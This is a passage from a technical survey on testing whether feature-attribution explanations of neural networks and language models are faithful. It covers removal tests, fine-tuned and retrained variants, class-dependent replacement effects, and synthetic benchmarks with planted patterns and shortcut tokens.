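The table shows the areas for Llama 3 8B with five underlying methods, first with direct scores and then with CAGE. Context length probing, as used here, removes sentences and measures how the distribution over all possible next tokens changes. ReAGent fills the gaps left by removed text with words predicted by another language model.

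| Underlying method | MorehopQA | Facts | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.474 → 0.412 | 0.299 → 0.290 | 0.429 → 0.412 |
| Attention times Integrated Gradients | 0.470 → 0.418 | 0.303 → 0.293 | 0.429 → 0.409 |
| Context length probing | 0.332 → 0.320 | 0.217 → 0.214 | 0.238 → 0.222 |
| ReAGent | 0.358 → 0.319 | 0.234 → 0.220 | 0.277 → 0.218 |
| Sentence removal | 0.341 → 0.307 | 0.245 → 0.227 | 0.285 → 0.221 |

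CAGE improved every result, but the choice of underlying method often mattered more. Integrated Gradients with the graph did worse on all three datasets than context length probing without it. Walker and Ewetz also tested Qwen 3 8B on all three datasets and smaller Llama and Qwen models on Math, and used a second version of the removal test. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons they tabulate for these tests, by an average of 11% on MorehopQA and Facts and 16% on Math. Some differences were negligible, such as 0.184 against 0.185.

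The 40% average gain in the paper's abstract comes from a different measure, used only on Math. This measure counts how many of the necessary sentences receive roughly equal shares, so an even spread scores higher whether or not the model used the sentences evenly. The paper does not compare CAGE with ContextCite or AT2.

*Tokengeist* (2026) applies a similar idea to conversations, where a later reply may rely on a document that the assistant summarized in an earlier one. On four open models, direct attribution found 11–38% of the annotated original sources, while tracing backwards turn by turn found 82–94%. The annotations record where information came from in the conversation, but the model may not have followed that path.

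### When the probabilities are hidden

Many commercial models return only text. One way to explain their responses is to remove sentences from the prompt, generate a new response each time and measure how much it differs from the original. A version of LIME that works this way can need 1,000 queries for a single prompt.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, instead train an explainer in advance. Their method, ESCI, first collects prompts and responses from the model and converts each sentence into a vector. It then trains a scoring network to give a low value, called energy, to prompts and responses that belong together and a high value to mismatched ones. Finally, it trains an interpreter to choose the prompt sentences $\tilde x$ that matter for a target sentence $y_T$, by minimising

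$$E(\tilde x,y_T)-E(x-\tilde x,y_T)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $m$ is the mask that selects $\tilde x$ from the prompt $x$. The chosen sentences should fit the target well, the remaining ones should fit it badly, and the last term keeps the selection small.

Training ESCI takes 20,000 queries, as many as LIME needs for 20 prompts at 1,000 queries each. After that, ESCI needs no further queries to the model, so it never checks whether the model would have answered differently without a given sentence. It infers explanations from which sentences tended to go together in past responses, and Rezaee and colleagues describe it as observational rather than causal.

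In their main test, a model had to write biographies from lists of facts about people. They ran the model once with only the selected facts and once with only the others. A separate language model then scored how far each new text implied the original target sentence. The table gives the difference between the two scores, so higher is better.

| Facts selected by | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
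| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME with text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Matching similar words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| The model that wrote the biography | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 |

ESCI did much better than chance and almost as well as LIME. But on sentence-vector similarity, simple word matching scored 0.240 for Llama, while ESCI scored only 0.023. Word matching is unusually strong here because biographies often repeat facts almost word for word.

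### Reasons stated by the model

The fourth row of the table comes from asking each model to score the sentences in its own prompt. Rezaee and colleagues write that ESCI beats these self-explanations, which is true for Llama, but Gemma's self-explanations scored highest of all. On sentence similarity, both models' self-explanations scored below zero, so the result also depends on the measure.

Models can also explain their answers in prose, either before or after giving them. Unlike a list of scores, prose can express how two facts combine or which assumption an answer depends on. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add that a model can adapt its wording to a reader's expertise. But they doubt that these explanations are faithful, because a model generates them by the same process as its answers, without access to a record of how it reached those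 answers. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

Many tests of fidelity remove the words that an explanation marks as important and check whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the result is hard to interpret because a model may answer the same prompt differently on another run, or change its answer because a comma is missing. A change after removal is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is faithful, unless researchers also repeat the original prompt and try harmless edits. The altered text may also look so unnatural that the model refuses to answer.

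Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging separately whether an explanation is actionable, meaning that it helps people make better decisions and act on them. For example, a model could list the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. They write that actionability complements fidelity but does not replace it, and that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

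How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its use. A doctor can check a list of evidence against the patient's records, and the list may be useful even if it had nothing to do with how the model produced its output. An engineer who wants to correct the model, or a patient who contests its decision, needs to know what caused the output. An unfaithful explanation could direct them to the wrong cause, even if it would help the doctor.

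### Answers that survive removal

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the context contains a sentence saying that it is Canberra. A model that learned this in training might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 with the sentence and 0.97 without it. The small drop shows that the model did not need the sentence, but the model may still have used it when it was present. The sentence and the stored knowledge may each have been enough, like the two favourable words in the saturation example.

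Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models may still predict a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one. They suggest that an unchanged answer can count as evidence against an explanation that named the removed words. That is fair if the explanation claimed that the answer depended on those words. An explanation that claimed only that the model used them could still be true.

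Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that context attribution should assign no source to a statement the model drew from its training. But a passage may score low even when the statement did not come from training, because the same fact may occur elsewhere in the context or in an earlier sentence of the response that the software left in place. If a passage scores high, the model may still have known the fact already and taken only the wording from the passage.

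In the biography test, the target sentence still scored 0.512 for Llama and 0.572 for Gemma after the facts selected by ESCI were removed. Rezaee and colleagues attribute such results to the models' stored knowledge. That is plausible for biographies of people who appear in the training data, but the scoring method forces a choice between "implied" and "contradicted", so a new text that omits the fact could also score around 0.5.

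Replacing a fact in a passage can reveal more than deleting it. Suppose a passage is edited to name Sydney instead of Canberra as Australia's capital. If the model then answers "Sydney", it can draw on the passage even when the passage conflicts with its stored knowledge. If it still answers "Canberra", its stored knowledge probably outweighed the edited passage. Neither result establishes how the model reached its original answer, when the passage and its stored knowledge agreed.

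## Testing fidelity by removing input

Removing part of the input and checking whether the output changes is also the usual way to test an explanation. If an attribution ranks the units of an input correctly, removing the highest-ranked ones should change the output a lot, and removing the lowest-ranked ones should change it little. Most comparisons between methods so far use some version of this test. It is popular because it needs no independent record of how the network reached its output. But the score also depends on what replaces the removed units, which class the network predicted and how confident it was.

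### The measures

DeYoung and colleagues used two measures in ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text models. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class and $r$ the set of highest-ranked units:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after removing the top units, so it should be large. Sufficiency is the fall when only those units remain, so it should be small. The two measures can give conflicting results for a correct explanation. For example, a review may contain both "charming" and "funny", either of which is enough for a favourable label, while the explanation names only "charming". If the probability of that label is 0.90 for the full review, 0.90 without "charming" and 0.88 for "charming" alone, comprehensiveness is 0, which looks like a complete failure, and sufficiency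 is 0.02, which is nearly perfect.

Both measures require choosing how many units to remove. A deletion curve avoids this choice by showing the output after each unit is removed, starting with the highest-ranked. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, summarized such curves by their switching point, the share of words that must be removed before the predicted class changes. For a small neural network classifying film reviews, the switching point was 6.4% with a gradient ranking, 6.6% with LIME and 68.4% with a random order. For newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity, the figures were 22%, 26% and 89%. Nguyen suggests that a few strong words often determine the sentiment of a review, while the evidence for a topic is spread over more words. A switching point of 22% is therefore good for the newsgroup messages but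 would be poor for the film reviews.

The same experiment included a logistic regression, a simple model in which the contribution of every word is known. On film reviews, ranking words by their exact contributions gave a switching point of 4.5%. LIME's switching point fell from 17.5% with 500 samples to 4.7% with 5,000. In this simple case, the removal test ranked the better explanations higher.

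The degradation score compares the deletion curves for the two orders of removal, as the test of AttnLRP did. If $q_i$ is the probability of the predicted class after step $i$ of $m$, the score is the average gap between the curves:

$$\text{DS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(q_i^{\text{least first}}-q_i^{\text{most first}}\big)$$

Suppose an input has three units. Removing the most important first gives outputs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and removing the least important first gives 0.85, 0.8 and 0.2. The gaps are 0.35, 0.5 and 0, so the score, which is their mean, is 0.28. The last gap is zero because all three units have been removed by then. The reversed ranking would score −0.28, and random rankings average about 0. The score compares two removal orders because some replacements lower the output whichever unit they replace, and with only one order that drop would count in the explanation's favour.

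### Inputs unlike the training data

A fall in the output has two possible causes. The network may have lost information it was using, or the altered input may be so unlike the training data that the network handles it badly. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, measured how much damage removal does by itself. They set randomly chosen parts of the input to zero, with no explanation involved, and recorded the accuracy of each network:

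| Data and network | Nothing removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler sensors, LSTM | 80.1% | 67.8% | 61.5% |
| Boiler sensors, convolutional | 82.2% | 68.9% | 57.9% |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 82.5% | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| Film reviews, transformer | 80.9% | 77.3% | 73.3% |

The boiler LSTM lost 18.6 percentage points when a random tenth of its input was missing. A copy trained further on recordings with gaps reached 73.2% with the same share missing. The remaining measurements therefore contained enough information to recover at least 11.7 of the lost points, but the original network did not use it.

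A model's output can also stay high on unfamiliar inputs. In 2018, Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word of a text for as long as the prediction stayed the same. Often only one or two words were left, and these made no sense to people, yet the models remained confident. A good sufficiency result can therefore come from a model's overconfidence on fragments rather than from a well-chosen set of words.

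Subtracting one deletion curve from the other removes this problem only if both orders produce equally strange inputs, and they may not. In a smooth time series, the top-ranked measurements often lie side by side, so setting them to zero creates a flat stretch. If the lowest-ranked ones are scattered, zeroing them creates many sudden drops. A network that detects rapid changes would react more strongly to the second series even if the ranking were perfect.

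### Retraining and fine-tuning

Hooker and colleagues answered the objection in 2019 with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the top-ranked units from every training and test input, trains a new network on what is left and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on inputs with gaps, the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. A large fall in accuracy means that the removed units carried information the new network could not recover from the remaining ones.

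However, the retrained network is not the one whose output needed explaining. Suppose the original classifier relies only on "charming" and ignores "funny". A correct explanation identifies "charming", ROAR removes it, and the retrained network learns to use "funny" instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. ROAR measures how much information the removed units held about the label that the rest of the input doesn't provide. This is a property of the data, and it gives little insight into why a network already in use produced a particular output.

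Rong and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the positions of the removed inputs can also reveal the class, much as a selector in L2X can encode the class for its predictor through the positions it selects. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since every attribution method needs its own retrained network.

Zheng and colleagues propose a cheaper compromise, F-Fidelity:

1. Copy the network and fine-tune the copy on inputs with up to 10% of their elements masked at random. One copy serves for all attribution methods, and random masks contain no code for the class.
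2. Compute each explanation on the original network.
3. Remove a random half of the top-ranked units, but never more than 10% of the whole input, and run the copy on the result.
4. Repeat this 50 times and average the change in accuracy. Do the same for the low-ranked units.

The cap keeps the test inputs similar to those used in fine-tuning. A recording of 600 time steps from 17 sensors has 10,200 measurements, so the cap is 1,020. If an explanation marks 5,100 measurements as important, the test removes 1,020 of them at a time instead of 2,550.

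To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from Integrated Gradients and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise. More noise should make an explanation worse, so they knew the correct order of the versions. They then computed the correlation between this order and the one each measure produced. For a convolutional network that recognizes human activities, the average correlation when removing top-ranked units was 0.02 for plain removal, 0.39 for ROAR and 1.00 for F-Fidelity, where 1 is a perfect match.

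Fine-tuning may not explain that result, because an earlier measure, R-Fidelity, reached 1.00 without it. R-Fidelity also removes only a random part of the top-ranked units, but runs the original network. Fine-tuning made a clearer difference for the boiler LSTM in the test that keeps the top-ranked units, where the correlations were 0.22 for plain removal, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. On two text datasets, plain removal already scored 0.93 or higher. All these tests compare an explanation with noisier copies of itself, which is easier than telling two different methods apart.

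Like ROAR, F-Fidelity tests a different model from the one in use, though its model is closer to the original. Fine-tuning changed the accuracy on complete boiler recordings from 80.1% to 77.2% for the LSTM and from 82.2% to 86.4% for the convolutional network. The more masking the fine-tuning used, the less often the fine-tuned copy agreed with the original. A network that learns to handle gaps may also learn to spread its reliance over more measurements. If the original relies on a single spike and the copy does not, an accurate explanation of the original will score badly on the copy.

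Zheng and colleagues recommend fine-tuning only if random masking lowers a network's accuracy. If accuracy holds up, as it did for the film-review LSTM, removing input without fine-tuning the network is the better test.

### Training the model to accept removal

The mismatch between the two models disappears if the deployed model has learned to handle missing input. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar proposed this for masked language models in 2023. They included randomly masked texts when fine-tuning a model for its task, then deployed and explained that same model.

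*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, on which Madsen also worked, applies the idea from the first stage of training. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore texts in which a special mask token has replaced some of the tokens. Each training text is assigned a random noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, and each of its tokens is masked with probability $t$. The model is therefore trained on texts with anywhere from a few tokens to almost all of them masked. The paper argues that the model consequently learns to treat a masked token as the absence of information at that position, and that removing tokens no longer produces unfamiliar inputs.

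This is the most direct reply to the objection, because the test runs the model that people use. But random masks still differ from the masks in a removal test. If four words in a 20-word text express an opinion, a random choice of four words will pick exactly those once in 4,845 draws on average. A removal test guided by a good explanation removes those four every time. A model that restores missing words may also fill in a favourable word after "The movie was very" and give the same rating, even though it relied on "good" when that word was present.

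Developers have to adopt the approach before or during training, so it can't help explain a model that was already trained without it. It may also reduce the model's performance, although the evidence is mixed. Steerling-8B's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation for training. Steerling-8B also differs from those models in several other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of masking.

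### When the replacement value suggests a class

Even a familiar-looking replacement can bias the test. Suppose a network labels vibration recordings "healthy" or "faulty", and healthy machines produce values near zero. Replacing the important part of a faulty recording with zeros makes the machine look healthy, so the output for "faulty" falls. Replacing the important part of a healthy recording with zeros leaves it looking healthy, so the explanation gets a low score however accurate it is.

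In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in four public datasets. Two contain engine noise, one readings from chip production (Wafer), and one the electricity use of household devices. They trained two types of convolutional network, ResNet and InceptionTime, and explained the predictions with five attribution methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input), Gradient SHAP and occlusion (which replaces parts of the series and records the change in output). They used 300 test series per class, removed 2% of the measurements at a time until half were gone, and computed the degradation score for each series.

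On FordB, one of the engine datasets, the scores for Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and occlusion had a long tail of high values for one class but lay close to zero for the other. An average over both classes would have hidden this difference.

Baer and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for differences between classes. For two classes with average scores $\overline{\text{DS}}_0$ and $\overline{\text{DS}}_1$, the class-adjusted score is

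$$\text{DS}_c=\overline{\text{DS}}-\alpha\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\left|\overline{\text{DS}}_1-\overline{\text{DS}}_0\right|$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. In their example, one class scores 1 and the other 0. The average is 0.5, which looks moderately good. With $\alpha=1$, the penalty is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0.

When both classes have equally many series and $\alpha=1$, the formula returns the average score of the lower-scoring class. For the other engine dataset, FordA, with InceptionTime, occlusion and zeros as the replacement, the published ordinary score was 0.205 and the adjusted score was −0.001. One class must therefore have averaged about 0.41 and the other about 0, so nearly all of the apparent success came from half of the data.

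With more than two classes, the penalty is half the average difference over all pairs of classes, so a single failing class can have little effect on it. If six classes score 0.3 and a seventh scores 0, the ordinary score is 0.257 and the adjusted score is still 0.214. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may understate the problem for the household devices, which have seven classes. Listing the score for each class would show the problem directly.

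Unequal class sizes make an ordinary average even less reliable. In the Wafer test data, 89% of the series belong to one class. If explanations for that class scored 0.6 and those for the other scored 0, the average over the whole test set would be 0.54, whereas it would be 0.30 if each class had the same number of series.

The choice of replacement can also reverse the ranking of the methods. The table shows ordinary degradation scores for InceptionTime on Wafer with three replacements: random noise with the same mean and spread as the series, the average of the measurements just before each point, and zero.

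| Replacement | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Gradient SHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.098 | 0.119 | 0.177 | −0.204 |
| Local average | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| Zero | 0.079 | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.278 |

Occlusion is by far the best of the four methods when the test replaces measurements with zeros and by far the worst when it replaces them with noise, although the network, the recordings and the explanations are the same. Occlusion also computes its scores by replacing measurements, so it probably has an advantage when the test uses a similar replacement.

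Baer and colleagues also tested how much the replacement value matters by setting measurements to constants from −2 to 2. All the series had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For occlusion with InceptionTime on Wafer, the adjusted score was −0.423 with a constant of −1.5 and 0.056 with a constant of 1. On the engine data, constants around 0.5 often did best, while most negative constants gave negative adjusted scores.

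These results are consistent with the idea that networks associate certain values with certain classes, but the study did not test this explanation separately. Another possible explanation is that the evidence is more concentrated for some classes than for others. A network may recognize a fault by one short pattern and label everything without it "healthy". In that case, no single short segment of a healthy recording determines the label, so a score near zero is correct and penalizing the attribution method for it is unfair. The next section covers a follow-up that uses artificial data to control what distinguishes the classes.

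Class effects may also explain a 2023 result from Schlegel and Keim, who compared 16 ways of replacing measurements and found that, for most datasets, no method changed more than 60% of the predictions. Baer and colleagues suggest that many of the series whose predictions did not change belonged to classes that the replacements happened to support.

### Removal scores for models that generate text

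Testing current decoder-only language models, which generate text from left to right, raises a different fairness problem because deleting whole words produces broken sentences. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a gentler test that treats each word's attribution score $s_i$, scaled to between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word. A word with a score of 0.8 stays in 80% of the random draws, and zeros replace its embedding in the rest.

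The test compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after this change, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $d_0$ be the distance when all embeddings are zero, $d_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when words stay with probability $s_i$, and $d_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when they stay with probability $1-s_i$. The soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness are

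$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\;d_0-d_{\text{keep}})}{d_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{d_{\text{remove}}}{d_0}$$

Higher values are better for both, unlike the older definition of sufficiency.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this design. A method that gives high scores to many words keeps more of the text, so the model's behavior changes less. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and reached 0.089. Random scores beat all six established methods in that comparison.

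Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. It raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$ chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. Suppose a method gives two words scores of 0.81 and 0.09, which average 0.45. If the target is 0.6, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the new scores are 0.9 and 0.3. The order of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

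They applied the corrected measures to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five datasets. Random scores now came last on sufficiency, as they should if the test works. They averaged 0.427 on Llama, where the attribution methods averaged 0.459 to 0.505, and 0.365 on Mistral, where the methods averaged 0.419 to 0.467. The results for comprehensiveness are much less clear. On one model, all the averages lay between 0.490 and 0.520, and random scores, at 0.499, did as well as or better than three of the eight methods. On the other, three methods scored below random.

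Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan propose in the same paper, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. On one of the models, it leads only because of BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Scores on BoolQ ranged from 1.56 to 2.40 because the altered prompts changed the output more than an empty prompt did, whereas all scores on the other four datasets were below 0.82. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, slightly behind raw attention and a method that zeroes one token at a time, which both average 0.57.

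Most methods also beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above 0.5. Huang and Chan say they cannot tell whether the methods rank the most important words wrongly or the models need much of the surrounding text before any word is useful. The second possibility is a version of the old objection, and their correction doesn't remove it, because an embedding of zeros is unfamiliar to these models however many words the test keeps.

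The procedure also has to specify what happens to attention when words are removed. Huang and Chan mainly let the model recompute it, so attention can shift to other words. A second version keeps the attention weights from the original run and measures what each word contributed under them. This comes closer to measuring what drove the particular output, but it tests a computation that the model never performs in use.

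### Scores that depend on confidence

A removal score can rise even when the explanations get no better. Rehman and Mondal (2026) found this in *SEA-Net* when they retrained MILLET, an existing time-series classifier that scores each time step as part of its prediction. They used artificial web-traffic data in which each class has a typical pattern at a known position. Their removal measure averages the fall in the predicted class's raw score as the top-ranked time steps are removed.

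MILLET scored 2.457 with a shorter training schedule and 12.060 with the original one, which was nearly four times as long. The architecture, code, data and measure were the same. A second measure, a 0-to-1 score for how highly the explanations ranked the time steps that contained the pattern, fell from 0.681 to 0.643. The longer schedule had only two runs, so the drop is weak evidence that the explanations got worse, but they clearly did not become five times better.

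Raw scores have no fixed scale. If all of a network's raw scores double, it predicts the same classes and its attributions rank the time steps in the same order, but every fall in the raw score is twice as large. Longer training tends to increase raw scores by making a network more confident. Even among networks with the same training schedule, the removal score could be a poor guide. In a single run, a simple convolutional network had the highest removal score of the retrained baselines, 3.826, but the lowest score for finding the pattern, 0.533.

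Using probabilities instead limits the scale but reverses the bias, because the probability of a very confident prediction barely changes when input is removed. In Nguyen's film-review experiment, the correlation between the network's confidence and the average fall in probability was −0.87 for the gradient ranking, so confident predictions made the same method look worse. With either kind of output, removal scores can be compared only between methods that explain the same trained network on the same inputs.

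### A test protocol

Baer and colleagues recommend reporting results by class and trying replacements that push the prediction towards different classes. Together with the other findings, this suggests the following procedure for comparing attribution methods on one network:

1. **Test the network before the explanations.** Remove 5% and 10% of the input at random and measure the accuracy. If it hardly changes, use plain removal on the original network. If it falls sharply, remove less at a time, and add a test on a fine-tuned copy, labelled as a test of the copy.
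2. **Hold everything else fixed.** Use the same trained network, inputs and output for every method, and state whether the output is a raw score or a probability. Remove the same number of units for every method, or the same expected number if the removal is random.
3. **Remove in both orders.** Record the curves for most important first and least important first, and report sufficiency as well, since a correct explanation may name only one of two interchangeable words.
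4. **Use several replacements.** For a time series, these could be zero, a local average, random noise and a segment from a real series of another class. For text, they could be deletion, a mask token if the model has learned one, and a plausible substitute word. Report each result separately, because an average over replacements would hide a reversal like the one on Wafer.
5. **Include random rankings.** Draw several and put them through exactly the same test. For a time series, also shift each heatmap by a random number of steps. This keeps the important measurements next to each other, so the altered series are about as unnatural as those of the real explanation.
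6. **Report every class.** Use equal numbers of inputs per class, and give the average for each class and its variation between inputs. With many classes, name the lowest score instead of relying on an adjusted average.

A method that beats the random rankings with every replacement and in every class has passed a demanding test. If it beats them only with zeros and only for one class, the more likely explanation is that zeros look like the other class. If it scores near zero for a class with every replacement, the ranking may be wrong, or the network may have no small set of decisive units for that class. Removal tests on real data cannot distinguish these two cases, because nobody knows which units the network should have used.

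## Testing fidelity against known answers and repeated runs

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by creating synthetic data. If they plant the only pattern that separates two classes, they know where the evidence is before they train a network.

### Planting a cause

The simplest way to make test data with a known answer is to add a pattern to noise. Software might generate 150 random measurements per series, add a wave to 60 of them, and record the wave's position in a mask of ones and zeros. The researcher then trains a network on the series, explains its outputs and compares the explanation's scores with the mask. Precision is the share of marked measurements that contain the pattern, and recall is the share of measurements containing the pattern that the explanation marked. If a heatmap marks 50 measurements and 40 of them lie in the wave, precision is 40/50, or 0.8, and recall is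 40/60, or about 0.67.

However, an accurate network doesn't have to use every planted cue. Suppose each of 900 measurements contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus a shift of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The sign of the average of any nine measurements gives the right class 99.9% of the time. A network that used only nine would be nearly perfect, and a faithful explanation of it would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01. Recall can therefore be low because the network ignores most of the cues, even when the explanation is faithful. Low precision is stronger evidence against an explanation, provided that the planted pattern is the only clue to the class.

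### Right moments, wrong channels

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built 70 artificial datasets, each with 50 channels and 50 time steps. They generated the background with seven different processes and planted a block of informative measurements in it. The block varied in shape and position, and covered more than 35% of the measurements in some designs and less than 5% in others. They trained recurrent networks, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer, kept the models with accuracy above 95%, and compared gradient methods, removal methods and sampled Shapley values with random scores.

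Their precision and recall weight each measurement by its score. Suppose four measurements score 6, 3, 2 and 1, the first and third carry the planted pattern, and the explanation marks the top two. Weighted precision is 6/9, or 0.67, and weighted recall is 6/8, or 0.75. One drawback is that a method can give a planted measurement a score of zero without losing any weighted recall, because the zero adds nothing to either sum.

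The architecture affected the results more than the method did, and many combinations of the two did little better than random scores. Methods often found the right time steps but marked nearly all the channels at those steps, whether or not the channels carried the pattern. The same methods separated the channels much better when a convolutional network treated the table as an image, or when the researchers rearranged the data into a single long channel. Ismail and colleagues attribute this to the mixing of time and channels, but leave the exact mechanism open.

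Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores the two dimensions separately and can use any attribution method:

1. Compute the attribution $R(X)$ for the original series.
2. Set all channels at step $t$ to zero, recompute the attribution and add up the absolute changes in all the scores. This gives the step's relevance, $\Delta_t$.
3. If $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, mask each channel separately and add up the changes in the same way. This gives the channel's relevance, $\Delta_i$.
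4. Multiply the two to get the final score, $\Delta_i\times\Delta_t$.

For a series with 50 steps and 50 channels, the full procedure needs about 2,550 extra attributions, or about 300 if only a tenth of the steps pass the threshold. A version that scores steps and channels independently needs 100.

The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for the temporal convolutional network. The planted block stays in one place in the first design and moves between series in the second. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several references.

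| Method | Middle box | Moving box |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

Rescaling raised the average precision of plain gradients from 0.328 to 0.381, but this is still poor. More than 35% of the measurements in the middle-box design carry the pattern, so random scores should have a precision of roughly 0.35 or more. Rescaling did not improve SmoothGrad, perhaps because that method adds its own noise.

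It is hard to tell how far later work has solved the channel problem. *WinTSR* (2024) adapts the rescaling idea to windows of time. Its evaluation measures how much the output changes after masking the top 5% to 15% of measurements, which does not show whether the method ranked the right channels first. *TimeSliver* (2026) uses planted patterns, but its answer key has one entry per time step, with no separate entries for channels. A method could therefore repeat the error that Ismail and colleagues found and still get a perfect score. Dynamask's earlier test did include channels, and in that test Dynamask ranked the measurements better than Integrated Gradients did.

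Zheng and colleagues show heatmaps from the artificial dataset FreqShapes, in which Integrated Gradients highlights areas much larger than the planted peaks and TimeX++ highlights the peaks themselves. The inventors of TimeX++ selected these examples, and in their own tests, which of the two methods ranked higher depended on the classifier.

For forecasting, *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) plants known causes in windows of 96 steps and four channels, from which a model predicts the next 24 steps. It compares its own method with gradients, occlusion, Dynamask, TIMING and others. Because the causes are known, the explanations can be checked without altering the input, so there is no need to choose a replacement value. But the data were designed to match the structure that the paper's own method assumes, so success on them is weak evidence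 about series with a different structure.

Another response is to change the network by training it with masked inputs. Ismail and colleagues (2021) report that this method, saliency-guided training, gave higher precision and recall on planted time series. They also checked removal tests on images of handwritten digits, where black background is a correct replacement for a missing part of a digit. Replacing pixels with the average value and retraining the network with ROAR each produced a different accuracy curve from replacing pixels with black.

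### Planted shortcuts in text

People have often marked the words that justify a text's label, but these marks are not a known answer in this sense because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, they cannot supply a controlled record of what the model relied on. A planted word comes closer to supplying one.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial tokens to film reviews and to comments labelled toxic or harmless. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

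- **Single token:** one of two new tokens determines the label.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

The altered examples made each dataset 20% larger. To check that the models had learned the shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues tested them on texts that each contained one. Models trained on the altered data averaged over 99.9% accuracy on these texts. Models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so the rest of the text did not help to predict the label.

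This check is much stronger than high accuracy alone, but for two-token shortcuts it doesn't show that the model uses both tokens. Both occur in every test text, so a model could score 100% by relying on just one. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by inserting single tokens into some of the ordinary training texts, where they did not affect the label.

The table shows precision on short film-review sentences. For the single-token shortcut, precision is the share of sentences in which the planted token ranked first. For the other two shortcuts, it is the average share of the planted tokens among the top two. A token's gradient score is the length of its gradient vector. Integrated Gradients explains the raw score, using the unknown-word token as the reference for the LSTM, a recurrent network, and the mask token for BERT. LIME uses 3,000 altered versions of each sentence.

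| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
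| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Gradient length identified the planted tokens almost perfectly for BERT, but for the LSTM it usually identified only one of the two. Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this explanation.

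The results also depended on the kind of shortcut. On longer film reviews, gradient times input always found the single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the shortcut was a token in context. Testing only the single-token shortcut, which is the easiest, would not have shown this weakness.

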